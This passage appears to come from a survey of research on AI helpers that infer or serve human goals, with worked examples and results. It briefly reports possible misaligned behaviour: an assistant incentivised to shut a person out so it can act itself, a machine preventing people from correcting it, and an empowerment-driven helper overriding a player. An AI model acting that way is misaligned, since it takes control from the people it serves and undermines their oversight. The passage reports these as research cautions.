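A helper that serves several people has to learn their goals from what they tell or show it, and they know that this will affect the result. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a helper that tries to maximise the total reward of everyone it serves, while each person tries to maximise her own. Each person may therefore have a reason to mislead the helper, which she would not have if she and the helper shared the same reward.

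Say a helper orders one dish for three friends and chooses by vote, breaking ties at random. Alice votes for sushi and Ben for pizza. Carla would get 0.5 units of enjoyment from Thai food, 0.4 from pizza and 0.1 from sushi. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, and she gets 0.33 on average. If she claims to want pizza, pizza wins and she gets 0.4.

This problem is very general. Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care much less about what they show the helper than about what it does afterwards, and the helper's rule involves no chance. If each person has a best way to act whatever the others do, the rule either allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide.

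The incentive to lie shrinks if lying costs something. Suppose each friend first eats a dish of her choice, and the helper treats that as her vote for a shared meal later. If Carla pretends to prefer pizza, she has to eat pizza now. Her total expected enjoyment is then:

| | Carla is honest | Carla pretends to prefer pizza |
|---|---|---|
| The friends only vote | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Each friend eats her choice first | 0.83 | 0.80 |

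Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with three people, three options and one demonstration each, demonstrating never makes lying worthwhile for someone who would have been honest in a vote. They say it removes the incentive to lie for one ninth of possible preferences. In the dinner example, the share is two ninths. If all divisions of Carla's enjoyment are equally likely, she can gain by lying for a third of them when the friends vote, but for only a ninth when they eat first.

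More demonstrations further discourage lying. Suppose the helper records the dish that Carla picks most often. To change the record, she has to pick something else at least half the time, and she loses at least 0.1 at each such meal. She can gain at most 0.5 from one shared meal, so with more than ten demonstrations she can't gain by lying. But if the helper will serve the winning dish every day for a year, the possible gain is 365 times as large, and ruling out a gain from lying takes more than 3,650 demonstrations. The protection works only when the demonstrations matter enough to her compared with what the helper does later.

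Even when people choose honestly, a helper may not learn from their choices which option is best for the group. Suppose Alice gets 0.6 from sushi and 0.4 from pizza, while Ben gets 0.6 from Thai food and 0.4 from pizza. Pizza gives the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them ever picks it. However long a helper watches them choose freely, it learns only their favourites.

Fickinger and colleagues propose a helper that carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made that choice before, so she has to reveal her second and third preferences as well. Their guarantee for this method is weak, because in the worst case the best possible total could exceed the total the method achieves by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's total enjoyment is equally large, so the helper never has to decide whether one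 person's goal matters more than another's.

### Helping without inferring a goal

Suppose someone stands in a hallway with several closed doors and the helper has no idea where she is going. It could still open doors. **Empowerment** is a way to measure how much this helps. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a situation $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

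where $A$ is a sequence of the person's actions, $S_T$ is the state $T$ steps later, and $p$ is a way of choosing among the sequences. $I$ is the mutual information between them:

$$I(A; S_T \mid s) = H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is therefore the uncertainty about where she will end up minus the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different results.

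If every action has one certain result, knowing her actions leaves no uncertainty about where she ends up, so the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. Someone who can reach four places has an empowerment of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the helper opens a door that lets her reach eight, this rises to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Opening another door to a place she can already reach adds nothing. Places she can reach only by chance don't count as control either. In a lift that ignores its buttons and stops at a random one of eight floors, her empowerment is zero.

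Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and a helper could move them without knowing her goal. They compared it with helpers that tried to infer the goal from her movements. With the person trapped in the centre, the results over 100 trials were:

| Helper | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
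| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The helpers that inferred the person's goal failed when they moved a block onto the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, and neither of them moved again. A helper that increases empowerment would move the block away because it limits where she can go. But this helper was slower than one with a short and correct list of goals, because it also cleared the way to places she didn't want to go.

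They then tested a helper with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The helper could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. Computing empowerment was too slow, so the researchers instead simulated ten random command sequences from each position and measured how widely the final positions varied. When this measure was added to the helper's reward, players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% when they used a helper trained without it. The new helper mostly steadied the craft. Players found that it made parts of the task easier, but they didn't reliably feel more in control.

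*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses a version of empowerment that is easier to learn from experience. **Effective empowerment** is the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later, so the helper doesn't have to search for the way of acting that would maximise it. The helper learns two predictions of the future, one that takes the person's current action into account and one that doesn't. When the two differ a lot, her action matters, and the helper receives a high reward.

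They also prove a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment and $J$ is her average reward, then over a long enough horizon

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably she picks better actions. Making $\mathcal{E}$ four times as large doubles the minimum that she can expect. But $J$ is an average over all the goals she might have, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over every possible state. A person who wants one particular thing may not benefit at all.

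In tests with the block grid, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' when there were two blocks and much better when there were more. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate human players. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
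|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but neither alternative clearly beat a helper that acted at random. The results therefore don't show how the new method would compare with a good method of inferring goals.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. During training, a language model estimates how likely each next piece of text is. If the first three pieces have a probability of 0.9 each and the fourth has 0.2, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.73 after three pieces and 0.15 after four. With a threshold of 0.5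 for the whole sequence, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. It is less clear that empowerment explains these results. The cup-and-bowl example also led to the advice to hold back when a guess is likely to be wrong, but without measuring anyone's options. The assistant also relies on a prediction of what the programmer will write, which is a kind of inference about her goal even though the method has no explicit representation of one.

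### When more options don't help

People often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason. Locking the front door at night also reduces the number of places a person can easily reach, but it may help her sleep.

Finishing a task can have the same effect. With three bites on a plate, a person can end up with any of eight combinations of eaten and uneaten bites (3 bits). Once she has eaten the marshmallow, only four combinations remain (2 bits), so a helper that maximized only her options would leave the plate full. Similarly, when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight in Lunar Lander, the helper overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because it can reach more places from the air than after landing.

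Adding empowerment, with a small weight, to a reward for landing avoided this. But then someone has to know that the goal is to land, even if they don't know where. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal works better when the helper can do it accurately, and they suggest combining the two methods.

More options for one person can also mean fewer for another. Suppose the helper pushes a box out of a doorway so that its user can reach eight places instead of four. If the box now blocks someone else's doorway, that person may be able to reach only four places instead of eight. The user gains one bit and the other person loses one, but the helper counts only the gain.

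*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in simulated grids with a user, a helper that moves boxes, and a bystander whose goals the helper doesn't serve. By its definition, a helper disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time, is lower than it would be with a reference helper, such as one that acts at random. The helper disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions.

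They also prove a condition under which it must happen. Suppose the helper chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander more often than the reference helper would, by a total of $\eta$ over the episode. If each one costs the bystander at least $\delta$, and everything else the helper does gives her back at most $\epsilon$, she loses overall whenever

$$\eta\delta > \epsilon$$

For example, 20 extra actions that each cost 0.1 are enough if her other gains come to less than 2.

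The percentages come from small grids built to make such conflicts visible, so they don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. They also compare the helper with another helper, not with an empty room. But the rates changed a lot when the researchers changed the helper's objective on the same grids, and more capable helpers weren't always worse for the bystander, so crowding doesn't fully explain the harm. A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to the helper's objective, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it, which again raises the problem of several targets.

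### Keeping options open until the goal is stated

A helper can value options because they may serve a goal it doesn't know yet, rather than for their own sake. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a "delayed specification" game, in which the person will state her goal later and the helper has to choose what to do until then. In one example, a restaurant prepares for a range of likely orders before any customers arrive. The robot that makes a pie crust while it waits for Alice to name a filling is in the same position.

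If there is a fixed probability $p$ at each step that the person states her goal, the best policy until then is to maximise a new reward:

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s)]$$

$\mathbb{E}[R(s)]$ is how good the present situation is, averaged over the goals she might have. $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s)]$ is how well the helper could do from there, on average, once it knows her goal. The policy also gives less weight to later steps as $p$ rises, because the waiting is likely to end sooner.

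A taxi driver can wait in the suburbs or in the city centre. Each step in the suburbs is worth 1 point if no passenger calls and 4 if one does, while each step in the centre is worth 0 or 10. If a passenger calls with probability $p$ at each step, the suburbs score $(1-p) + 4p$ on average and the centre scores $10p$, so the centre is better when $p$ is above one seventh.

Turner and colleagues used this game to test a method that penalises a robot for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals. In a grid where the robot could push a crate into a corner and never get it out, the researchers gave it a new goal after ten steps. The robot scored higher with the penalty than without it for 78% of 1,000 random goals. In a second grid, where the robot could bump into a person walking back and forth, it scored higher with the penalty for only 49%, and the researchers couldn't explain the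 difference.

This approach avoids some of the problems with empowerment. It counts an option only to the extent that the person might want it, so a helper has no reason to clear the way to a room that nobody would use. Once she asks for the marshmallow, the helper stops keeping options open and brings it. But a designer has to specify which goals she might have and how likely they are. The model also assumes that she eventually states her goal in full, which someone still learning what she likes can't do.

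The options are also the helper's, not the person's. A robot can stay ready for any request by standing in the middle of a narrow kitchen, where it can reach every cupboard but blocks the person's way. In the model, the person always manages to state her goal, whatever the helper does, but Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared space a machine may prevent people from correcting it or move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

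## Tests with simulated partners

A helper that learns by trial and error needs more practice than any volunteer could give it. Researchers therefore usually train helpers with simulated people, which are programs that receive a goal and act on it. Simulated people also make helpers easier to test, because the researchers know each simulated person's goal. They can run the same simulated person on the same task with several helpers and then alone, which gives an unaided baseline.

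A simulated person does only what its programmers wrote or what it learned from training data. If it always walks straight to what it wants, a helper that expects this will score well even if real people wander. It also shows no annoyance at interruptions unless somebody programs it to. A simulation can therefore show that a helper saves steps for a certain kind of person, but not that such people exist or that they would want the help.

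### Helping to build an unknown house

Most earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues made one with more than $10^{400}$. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The person can see a blueprint of the house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does with them. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and there are ten block types, counting air, so the game has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment.

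The blueprints come from houses that people built for an earlier project, and the researchers held some out for testing. Both players gain a point when either places or breaks a block correctly, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly. Some help, such as digging out the foundation after the person has marked its outline, requires little knowledge of the blueprint, while adding the final decorations requires much more.

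The researchers first chose a fixed human model, which turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker, as described earlier. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method that tries out actions and makes the ones that lead to more reward more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when it had the blueprint, but learned to build almost nothing without it.

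The scoring helps explain this. If a block has probability $p$ of being right, placing it earns an expected

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

points, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant picks from many locations and block types, so it is nearly always wrong, and the first thing it learns is to stop placing blocks. It then gets little practice at placing the right ones. The reward is also a noisy signal, because it rises and falls with the person's actions as well as the assistant's.

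Removing the assistant's memory, changing its reward and adding extra training on correct blocks helped only slightly. The table shows averages over 1,000 test houses, all with the same human model:

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
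| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions makes the signal less noisy, but it also gives the assistant a different goal. If a wall needs 50 blocks, the shared reward gives the assistant 50 points for the finished wall, whoever builds it. The changed reward gives it 20 points if the person places 30 of the blocks, and 50 if the assistant places them all. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting and act instead. Two of the three measures in the table wouldn't reveal the problem. If the assistant shut the person out and finished the house itself, the person would take fewer actions and the assistant's share would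 rise, just as when it helps.

### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, which requires predicting what each move leads to and evaluating the result. In the building game, what a move leads to depends on what the person does next, and how good the result is depends on the blueprint, neither of which the assistant can see.

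AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from everything that has happened so far. For each location, the network gives the probability of each type of block in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests promising actions for the assistant, and estimates how much reward is still to come.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a spot should be stone. Placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The search then picks a likely next action for the person, works out what the house would look like, and continues from there. After many simulations, the assistant takes an action that the search favoured.

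The separation makes learning easier because the network doesn't have to discover the goal through trial and error. During training, the researchers compare the network's predictions with the real blueprint, so it learns about every location in the house, even on turns when the assistant did nothing. PPO had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward.

With this method, the human model took 158 actions instead of 200, and the assistant built 27% of the house. In a separate test, an assistant without memory built none of it, as we would expect from the theory of hidden goals. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned to choose good actions without it.

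### Choosing a person to practise with

These results depend on the model of the human, so the researchers compared eight such models. They recorded 18 sessions of five people building houses. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant. Two models learned to build houses efficiently through trial and error, without the recordings. Three learned to imitate the recordings of the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three used a method called piKL, which starts from an imitation model and searches ahead for actions that are both humanlike and rewarding.

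In the table below, a higher prediction error means that the model gave lower probabilities to what people did when building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Trial and error, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
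| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two trial-and-error models built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. The imitation models predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, probably because their small errors added up. One odd block can put the model in a situation that never occurred in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The piKL models did well on both measures.

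The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants that had practised with piKL models generally did best, and those that had practised with the two trial-and-error models did worst. This result suggests caution about assuming that people are nearly rational, as many of the theories described earlier do. The best imitation model also predicted the recordings better with memory (an error of 1.89) than without it (2.13), which is evidence against another common assumption, that a person's next action depends only on her goal and the present situation.

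Five people are a small sample, though, and their assistant was a skilled human. People may behave differently with a machine that makes mistakes no human would make.

### Sixteen people and three assistants

For their final tests, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model trained on all the sessions as the simulated person. It was more capable than the earlier simulated person and completed 90% of the house alone in 245 actions. With AssistanceZero's help, it completed 93% in 179 actions.

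They compared this with two assistants that resemble common AI products. One learned to predict a builder's next action and acted only when it was confident, much as autocomplete does. The other started from the same model and then learned to imitate the experienced player from the assisted sessions. The simulated person still needed 240 actions with the first assistant and 241 with the second.

The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions to learn from, and the researchers didn't test the further training on human ratings that chatbots receive. They say such ratings would be hard to collect here because more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a single step left helped. The comparison therefore shows that practice with a good simulated person can beat imitating a few recordings, but not what an assistant could learn from a large amount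 of human feedback.

Sixteen people then played the game. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions whose order varied: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. They didn't know which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, the imitation-trained assistant's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

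Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had put several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two, it would break the others. The human expert was still clearly better. Everyone had a blueprint to follow, so the study can't show how AssistanceZero would respond to someone who changes her mind halfway through. The study also counted blocks, which leaves out any time people spent checking the assistant's work.

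### Guessing what someone is doing at home

In a home, a helper often has to start before it knows the whole task. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tests such a helper in a simulated apartment. A simulated person does a chore, such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher, while the helper tries to work out the chore and speed it up. The 661 possible goals differ in which objects the person needs, how many of each, and where they go.

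Their helper, also called NOPA, uses a neural network to propose 20 goals and then simulates how a person with each goal would act over the next 15 steps. If the real action isn't part of a simulated plan, it drops that goal. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are up, it proposes 20 more. It then looks for a useful step that appears in many of the remaining predictions. For each step, it calculates

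$$p \times \text{steps saved} - \text{the helper's own steps} - \text{a penalty for disturbing the home}$$

where $p$ is the share of predictions that include the step. Suppose 12 out of 20 predictions include a plate on the kitchen table, which would take the person 50 steps and the helper 10. The expected saving is $0.6 \times 40 = 24$ steps. Subtracting the helper's own 10 leaves 14, before any penalty. Unlike the assistants in Jarrassé and colleagues' framework, this one counts its own effort.

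This rule produces some sensible behaviour that nobody programmed directly. If NOPA is confident that the person needs plates but unsure which table they are for, it may hand them to her, since she will be holding them whichever table she has in mind. If it has picked up a fork that she turns out not to need, it puts it back.

NOPA helped more than every other method tested, including one that acted on the single most likely goal and one that adapted empowerment to help without inferring a goal. Its advantage over the single-goal method was larger when the neural network had less training data and made worse guesses. Ten people then took the simulated person's place in 40 trials. The methods they tried ranked in the same order, and NOPA's results with people didn't differ significantly from its results in simulation.

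### The cost of committing too early

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to guess the goal directly, without simulating a plan for each possibility. The model lists several goals and gives each a probability. Nobody tells it which goal was correct. Instead, its reward during training depends on how well its list explains what the person did:

$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid g_i)\,P(g_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

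Here $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to goal $g_i$, $P(a \mid g_i)$ is how likely the person's actions $a$ would be if that were her goal, and $P(g_i)$ is how plausible the goal was to begin with. A planning program or a larger language model estimates the last two. The second sum rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over several goals.

For example, suppose the product $P(a \mid g_i)P(g_i)$ is 0.08 for setting the table and 0.02 for loading the dishwasher. The model's reward is −2.53 if it is certain that the goal is setting the table, and also −2.53 if it gives each goal 50%. Its highest possible reward is −2.30, which it gets by giving the table 80% and the dishwasher 20%, the same probabilities as Bayes' rule.

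In a simplified grid version of the task, a person brings two coloured objects together and the helper has to work out which two. The trained helpers gave speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, depending on the language model used. In simulated apartments, the best speed-up was 19.1%, so a chore that would otherwise take 100 steps took about 84. The same model's speed-up before training was only 2.3%.

NOPA's tests included a helper that was given the goal in advance, and its speed-up was 129%. That figure isn't a fair target for MindZero, which, unlike NOPA, could not observe everything in the apartment.

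Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what mattered in the apartments:

| Version | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without judging how plausible each goal is | 17.0% |
| With only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| Without the reward for spreading probabilities | 5.2% |

The last two rows show how committing early can create extra work. When the person has picked up one plate, she could be setting the table or loading the dishwasher. If the helper takes a second plate to the dishwasher and she wanted it on the table, someone has to bring it back. Without the plausibility check, the model can earn a high reward by listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, because then anything the person picks up fits it.

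A helper can also fail by never committing to one prediction. On the grid, two large general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave no speed-up. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning around and didn't pick anything up before the task ended. In the apartments, the same models gave speed-ups of 9.4% and 17.7%. Both now have stronger successors, so these figures don't show what the best general models can do today.

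Twelve students then did four chores in the simulated apartments, controlling the simulated person through a computer screen. The average speed-up was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. With the small model before training, the students were slower on two of the four chores than alone. One of these took an average of 47 steps alone and 58 with help.

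### Averaging over goals or betting on one

A helper that is unsure which of several goals a person has can choose the action that works best on average across those goals, or it can pick one goal according to its probability and act as if that goal were certain. CLIPS, the helper in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), uses the average. It infers the goal from the person's movements and instructions.

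In one of their puzzles, a person asks CLIPS to unlock "the red door" when there are two. One door leads to a blue gem and a green gem, while the other is useful for only one of them. CLIPS unlocks the door that leads to both. To see why, suppose the two gems are equally likely, and use these invented costs:

| | She wants blue | She wants green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door to both gems | 12 | 12 | 12 |
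| Door to the blue gem only | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Averaging favours the first door. A helper that picks a goal at random will pick blue half the time and unlock the second door, an unnecessary risk that brings its expected cost to 16.

Averaging has a different weakness. CLIPS scores actions in much the same way as the hindsight approximation described earlier, so it assigns no value to asking a question. If no door served both goals, it would have to choose the door with the better expected result, even if a short question would have revealed the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding questions in future work.

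Helpers that chose one reading of the instruction at random needed plans about one and a half times as long as those of CLIPS. But these helpers also ignored what the person had been doing, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from averaging.

CLIPS also avoids a mistake similar to the feedback loop in Javdani and colleagues' work. Its human model assumes that the person has a plan for both herself and the helper. If the helper hasn't moved yet, it could take its own inaction as a sign that her plan doesn't require any help, and so continue to do nothing. CLIPS therefore updates its belief using only the person's actions and words.

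### When a question is worth asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether an assistant should ask a clarifying question or act at once. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the person might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts questions, simulates how the person would answer under each meaning, and estimates how much better its response would be afterwards. It asks only if this improvement, the value of information, outweighs the effort of reading and answering the question.

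What happens after a wrong answer also matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, and a question costs 0.1 but removes all doubt. If the first answer is final, answering at once is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the person can correct a wrong answer at a cost of 0.15, after which the assistant gets it right. Answering at once is then worth

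$$0.7 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.15) = 0.955$$

and the assistant should answer without asking. A correction costs more than a question here, but the person needs to make one only 30% of the time.

One test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that asks whatever will most reduce its uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve its response. These results are for a small language model and a user willing to read 350 words and write 175 per message:

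| Method | Can the user correct answers? | Questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | No | 5.5 | – | 0.545 |
| REVOIR | Yes | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.567 |
| Reducing uncertainty | No | 8.7 | – | 0.530 |
| Reducing uncertainty | Yes | 8.6 | 1.7 | 0.562 |

When the user could make corrections, REVOIR asked half as many questions, while the other version hardly changed. The pattern was weaker when the user had less patience. With limits of 100 and 50 words, the number of questions REVOIR asked fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the total including corrections rose to 2.2.

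The differences in score are small, partly because the range of achievable scores is narrow. The same language model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and only 0.619 when it had the correct answer and just had to reword it. The scoring also had a loophole, since it didn't count the time it takes to read a long answer. One newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered several possible meanings at once, for instance by listing the actors from four versions of the film, and outscored all the methods that asked questions. Some users might like such answers, which resemble clearing the way to both the cup and the bowl.

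The second test took place in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to cook for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about as many as an assistant that always asked. In this test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, like the reward-learning robot in the pie example, which couldn't start on the crust and ask about the filling later.

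### When the simulated user doesn't match the assistant's model

Like many helpers in this section, REVOIR uses a model of the human to predict how the user will answer. If the same model had also played the user, the predictions would have been unrealistically good. So in the question-answering test, the researchers simulated the user with a different language model and different instructions, and gave only the simulated user the question's intended meaning.

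They then increased the mismatch. In one test, the user gave an unhelpful reply 20% of the time, such as "Just go with your best guess," which REVOIR's human model didn't account for. REVOIR still scored highest when its first answer was final. When the user could make corrections, it scored highest with the larger of two language models. With the smaller one, it came within 0.004 of the version that reduces uncertainty, while asking about half as many questions. The researchers also raised the share of unhelpful replies in steps to 90%. REVOIR and the uncertainty-reducing version maintained their performance, while the assistants without an explicit belief about the user's meaning got worse.

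This test is harder than most simulations, but it still covers only a mismatch that the researchers had thought of. They also checked the simulated user against human judgment. Annotators read finished conversations, imagined they had asked the original question, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations.

The annotators agreed with the simulated user in 64 of the 71 cases where it accepted an answer, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected one. The simulated user was therefore stricter than people would be, and the tests may exaggerate how often an assistant needs to be corrected. The annotators only read the conversations, so their judgments don't show how many questions people would be willing to answer.

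## Controlled experiments with people

Fern and colleagues tested their helper on 12 graduate students in computer science, who played two computer games. In the first, a student started in the middle of a grid of 49 rooms and had to fetch wood, food or gold, opening a door at every step. The helper could open one door after each of her actions. With two versions of the helper, students needed 55% and 51% fewer actions than a perfect player would have needed alone. Even a helper that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the student always had to open the first door herself.

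In the second game, the students cooked one of eight dishes, and the helper could do everything except pour ingredients or put them back on the shelf. The savings were 64% and 54%. The less successful version was more cautious and often waited until one dish was much more likely than the rest.

Fern and colleagues calculated the unaided baseline instead of measuring it. The true savings were probably larger, since students without help would sometimes have taken a longer route than a perfect player. But a count of actions doesn't show whether people liked the help. Some students took the same route whatever the helper did.

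### Two ways to share a joystick

Javdani and colleagues measured both performance and preference in experiments that compared two kinds of shared autonomy. **Blending**, the established method, predicts the person's goal but lets her steer alone until the prediction is sufficiently certain. It then combines her joystick command with the movement that would best reach that goal. Their own **policy method** uses the hindsight approximation described earlier to help towards all the likely goals from the start. With three bites on a plate, for example, it can point the fork downwards straight away, because the person will need that for any of them.

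Blending also has a weakness unrelated to confidence. It chooses the robot's movement separately from the person's and doesn't check the combination. If the person steers left around a glass while the robot steers right, the average of the two movements may go straight into the glass.

### Picking up a cup

In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. After practising with both methods, they picked up each object once with each method. The policy method was faster and needed less joystick movement.

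Participants noticed that the policy method was faster, but they felt significantly less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the policy method). This preference for blending wasn't statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance in a group of ten. It still surprised Javdani and colleagues, because earlier studies had found that people usually preferred the faster method, even when it gave them less control. One participant got faster with practice but disliked the feeling that the arm "has a mind of its own".

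### Spearing a bite of food

For the second experiment, which used the three bites on a plate, the researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people from the local community and analysed the results of 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the policy method and full autonomy, in which the arm chose the bite.

The joystick moved the arm in only two directions at a time, so people steering directly had to switch between three modes to position and turn the fork. Once the fork was above the bite, the robot speared it and served it automatically. The table shows how the policy method compared with the others:

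| | Compared with direct control | Compared with blending | Compared with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | More | More | No clear difference |
| Time to line up the fork | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| Mode switches | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Joystick movement | Less | Less | More |
| Feeling of control | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Preference ranking | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |

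Eight of the 22 people never switched modes with the policy method. Blending, by contrast, was no better than direct control on success, time or mode switches. It reduced joystick movement but came last in the average ranking.

People said aloud which bite they wanted before each attempt, except with full autonomy, where the arm chose. The success rate for full autonomy therefore measures how often the arm picked up a bite, not how often it picked up the right one. Its speed has the same limitation. On average, people ranked direct control above full autonomy, although direct control was worse on every objective measure. That difference in ranking wasn't statistically significant either.

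Keeping the person involved may also have improved accuracy. The camera sometimes misjudged where a bite was, and some people corrected the fork's position by hand. The policy method made this harder because it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot.

How much control people had also affected what they blamed for failures. Eight people had a failed attempt with full autonomy, and five of them criticised the algorithm. Nineteen failed at least once when steering directly, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the joystick or their view of the plate. When people shared control with the robot, they didn't blame the algorithm for its mistakes.

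### Why the preferences differed

People leaned towards blending when picking up objects but clearly preferred the policy method when spearing food, possibly because spearing food was harder. Turning a fork with a two-direction joystick is tedious, and earlier studies had suggested that people will give up more control when a task is difficult. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have made full autonomy popular.

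A better explanation is that people needed help at different times in the two tasks. Picking up a cup required little turning of the hand, and most of it came at the end. By then the arm was close to one object, so blending was confident enough about the goal to do the turning. With the food, people had to turn the fork at the beginning, when any of the three bites might still be the goal. Blending took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help. With the policy method, lining up the fork took only 18.5 seconds in total.

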